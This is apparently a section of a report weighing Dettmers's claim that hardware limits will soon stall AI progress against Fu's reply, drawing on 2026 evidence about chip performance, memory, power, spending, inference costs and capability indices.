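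Suppose a language model with 100 billion one-byte weights runs on a chip that can read 8 trillion bytes and do 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. To produce one token, the chip takes 12.5 milliseconds to read every weight. It does about two operations per weight, which takes only 0.05 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. If the chip serves 100 users at once, it reads each weight once and uses it for all of them, and the arithmetic takes 5 of the 12.5 milliseconds. This ignores the record of each conversation, which the chip also has to read. Dettmers points out that large models are therefore cheap to run only for companies with many users.

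### Linear gains from exponential resources

Dettmers also claims that steady improvement in any field takes exponentially growing resources, partly because most new ideas are refinements of old ones. His example is particle physics, where increasingly expensive experiments have mostly ruled out theories.

In AI, he says, better graphics processors (GPUs) used to cancel out this effect. Their performance per dollar grew exponentially, so developers got steady progress for roughly steady spending. He thinks this ended around 2018. Since then chip makers have relied on improvements that work only once, such as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips close to the processor, and shorter numbers, first of 16 bits, then 8, then 4. Halving the length of the numbers can roughly double a chip's speed, but there is little room to go below 4 bits. Dettmers expected gains from better connections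 between chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

### How much depends on physical work

Dettmers uses "true AGI" to mean AI that can do everything people can, including economically meaningful physical work. He expects robots to have a limited impact because data from the physical world are too expensive to collect. This argument doesn't depend on GPUs, because somebody would have to collect the data even if chips were infinitely fast.

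The ten-domain score and many other definitions of AGI leave out physical work. Under those definitions, only the hardware argument remains, and it implies only that progress will soon slow. Whether machines reach AGI before then depends on how far they still have to go. Someone who thinks GPT-6 Astra is already an AGI could accept everything Dettmers says about chips.

He calls physical work the largest sector of the economy, but he also says that factories are already automated and that the remaining tasks, such as sewing sleeves onto T-shirts, mostly aren't worth automating. If so, failing at those tasks should hardly count against a machine under a standard based on economic value. Nursing and building repairs would be better examples, because people pay a great deal for both.

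### Fu's reply

Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises Fu's case. Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4, often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do. When a finished model answers users, the figure is often below 10%. Fu thinks better software, designed together with the hardware, could recover much of this unused capacity. He adds that the models of late 2025 had been trained on old hardware, so they were weak evidence of what clusters of more than 100,000 new GPUs would produce.

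Raising training efficiency from 20% to 100% would multiply the useful computation by five, though no real system reaches 100%. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Perfect efficiency would equal about one year of that growth, and developers could gain it only once.

Dettmers's argument also predicts some of the low use of the arithmetic units, since in the example above they are idle while waiting for memory. *RPU* (2026), a chip-design paper, explains that reasoning models make this worse because they write long outputs and do little arithmetic for each byte they move. Its proposed chip prioritizes memory bandwidth and uses a form of HBM that has less capacity but costs less and uses less energy. Some of Fu's reserve may therefore be available only with new chips.

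Dettmers's own research is good evidence for Fu's view of software. In 2024 he worked with a small model that solved about 0% of the problems in SWE-bench, the software test discussed earlier. He corrected the function names in its commands, made sure each command ended properly, and fixed other small errors. The score rose to 24%, close to GPT-4o's 25% at the time. These fixes brought a weak model closer to the best models without improving the best models, which is the kind of gain Dettmers thinks will remain.

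Dettmers and Fu agree that AI is already useful. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu said that AI agents can now help with even very hard work, such as writing the low-level programs that run on GPUs. Dettmers told listeners to use agents or be left behind. If AGI meant only a system that is useful across many kinds of work, Fu's examples would be strong evidence that it already exists.

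OpenAI's charter requires more than that, because a tool can help a worker without being able to replace one. Dettmers spent over 100 hours building agents to handle his email and found he was faster using Gmail himself. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models in November 2026 on tasks from its own staff's work, and that none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

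### What happened to chips and models in 2026

The claim that GPUs had stopped improving has not held up well. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. This is almost exactly the rate Genewein and colleagues give for computer hardware over the past six decades. The improvement was uneven, with performance per dollar nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending.

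Dettmers could reply that some of this came from one-off improvements such as shorter numbers. Evidence about the underlying components also supports him. Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* notes that transistor density at the best available price stopped improving more than a decade ago, although the most expensive chips kept getting denser. An older forecast, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, predicts that GPUs made from the current type of transistor will plateau between 2027 and 2035.

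Progress in models has followed the pattern Dettmers described, but without the slowdown he expected. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. So developers are spending exponentially more for linear gains, at least on this index. But equal gains on the index can differ greatly in practical importance, and those of 2026 included the perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 and the Navier–Stokes proof. The first of Dettmers's one or two years has passed, and the second runs until December 2027.

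His argument also puts too much weight on chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware improves about 1.5-fold, investment in it grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third. Together, these trends increase effective computation about 11-fold a year. If chips stopped improving but the other two trends continued, it would still grow 7.5-fold a year. Growth would nearly halt only if investment and algorithms stalled too.

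Dettmers expects algorithmic progress to stall because he thinks the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, is close to physically optimal. But models can also learn to use the same design better. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* reports that a model needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while a newer one needed only 5 million that December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

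### Why cheaper is not the same as better

In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. For example, in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for 0.04 cents a question. Tabarrok (2026) repeats this example in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*.

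The rate varies a lot between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. Prices can also fall because companies compete harder, without any technical improvement. Genewein and colleagues therefore assume the underlying cost of a fixed task falls only fourfold a year. Even at that rate, work that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

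All these figures cover tasks that some model can already do, since a task no model can do has no cost to track. Airline tickets have become much cheaper since the 1970s, but passenger jets fly no faster. AI could likewise keep getting cheaper for years after the best models stop improving. Even then, Genewein and colleagues expect cheap access to today's abilities to transform cognitive work.

Lower costs can sometimes help with problems at the frontier. Suppose a model solves a problem once in every 1,000 attempts, and a computer can check the answers. A thousand independent attempts then have a 63% chance of including a correct one. They would cost $300 at 30 cents each, but 40 cents in total at GPT-5.6 Luna's price. This doesn't work if the model's chance of success is zero or nobody can recognise a correct answer. Roodman's figure is therefore strong evidence that efficiency gains have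 not run out, but weak evidence that models will acquire abilities they lack.

### Memory, packaging, power and money

Memory is the shortage that fits Dettmers's argument best. Epoch AI reports that AI chips consumed more than 90% of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) produced in 2025, and that prices jumped in early 2026 because demand exceeded supply. AI companies therefore can't get much more by outbidding other buyers, so manufacturers have to make more. Advanced packaging, which mounts processors and HBM side by side on one base to shorten the distance data travel, is a related constraint because it needs specialised factories.

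Engineers have still eased the memory problem. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* report that the memory bandwidth of GPUs rises two- to threefold with each generation, although the delay before data start to arrive has not improved. Manufacturing limits can also change. As a PhD student, Dettmers wrote that memory stacked in layers was barely economical because so much of it was faulty. HBM is stacked this way, and manufacturers now can't meet demand for it.

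Power is harder to expand quickly. The largest AI data centres are approaching one gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and a new one of that size takes about two years to build. If computation at a one-gigawatt site grew fivefold a year, as training computation has, and its chips became no more efficient, the site would need 625 gigawatts after four years, more than the United States uses on average. More efficient chips and longer training runs can supply some of the growth, but not all of it for long.

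Spending can't keep growing at its present rate for long either. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure has been growing fourfold a year and reached an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would reach about $2.5 trillion a year in three more years. Still, Epoch AI judged in August that financing was unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth.

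### How to tell whether the limit binds

These are limits of engineering and economics. Today's chips use far more energy than the Landauer limit requires, and more factories, power plants or money would relax every shortage described above. Dettmers compares computers to the human brain, which he says can't grow because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support two larger brains. But a data centre isn't limited by digestion and can buy more electricity. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* points out that diminishing returns or regulation could still slow progress long before any physical limit.

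If a shortage of hardware were holding AI back, training computation would grow much more slowly than fivefold a year, and the best models would improve more slowly soon afterwards. The same slowdowns could happen if investors lost interest, but then chips, memory and electricity would become cheaper, whereas a shortage would make them more expensive. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage would also raise the price of the most capable models, while everyday users would move to smaller ones.

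Dettmers's claim about diminishing returns needs a different test. If extra resources will soon stop improving capabilities, as he claims, the capabilities index should flatten even while training computation keeps growing fivefold a year. The index had not flattened by November 2026.
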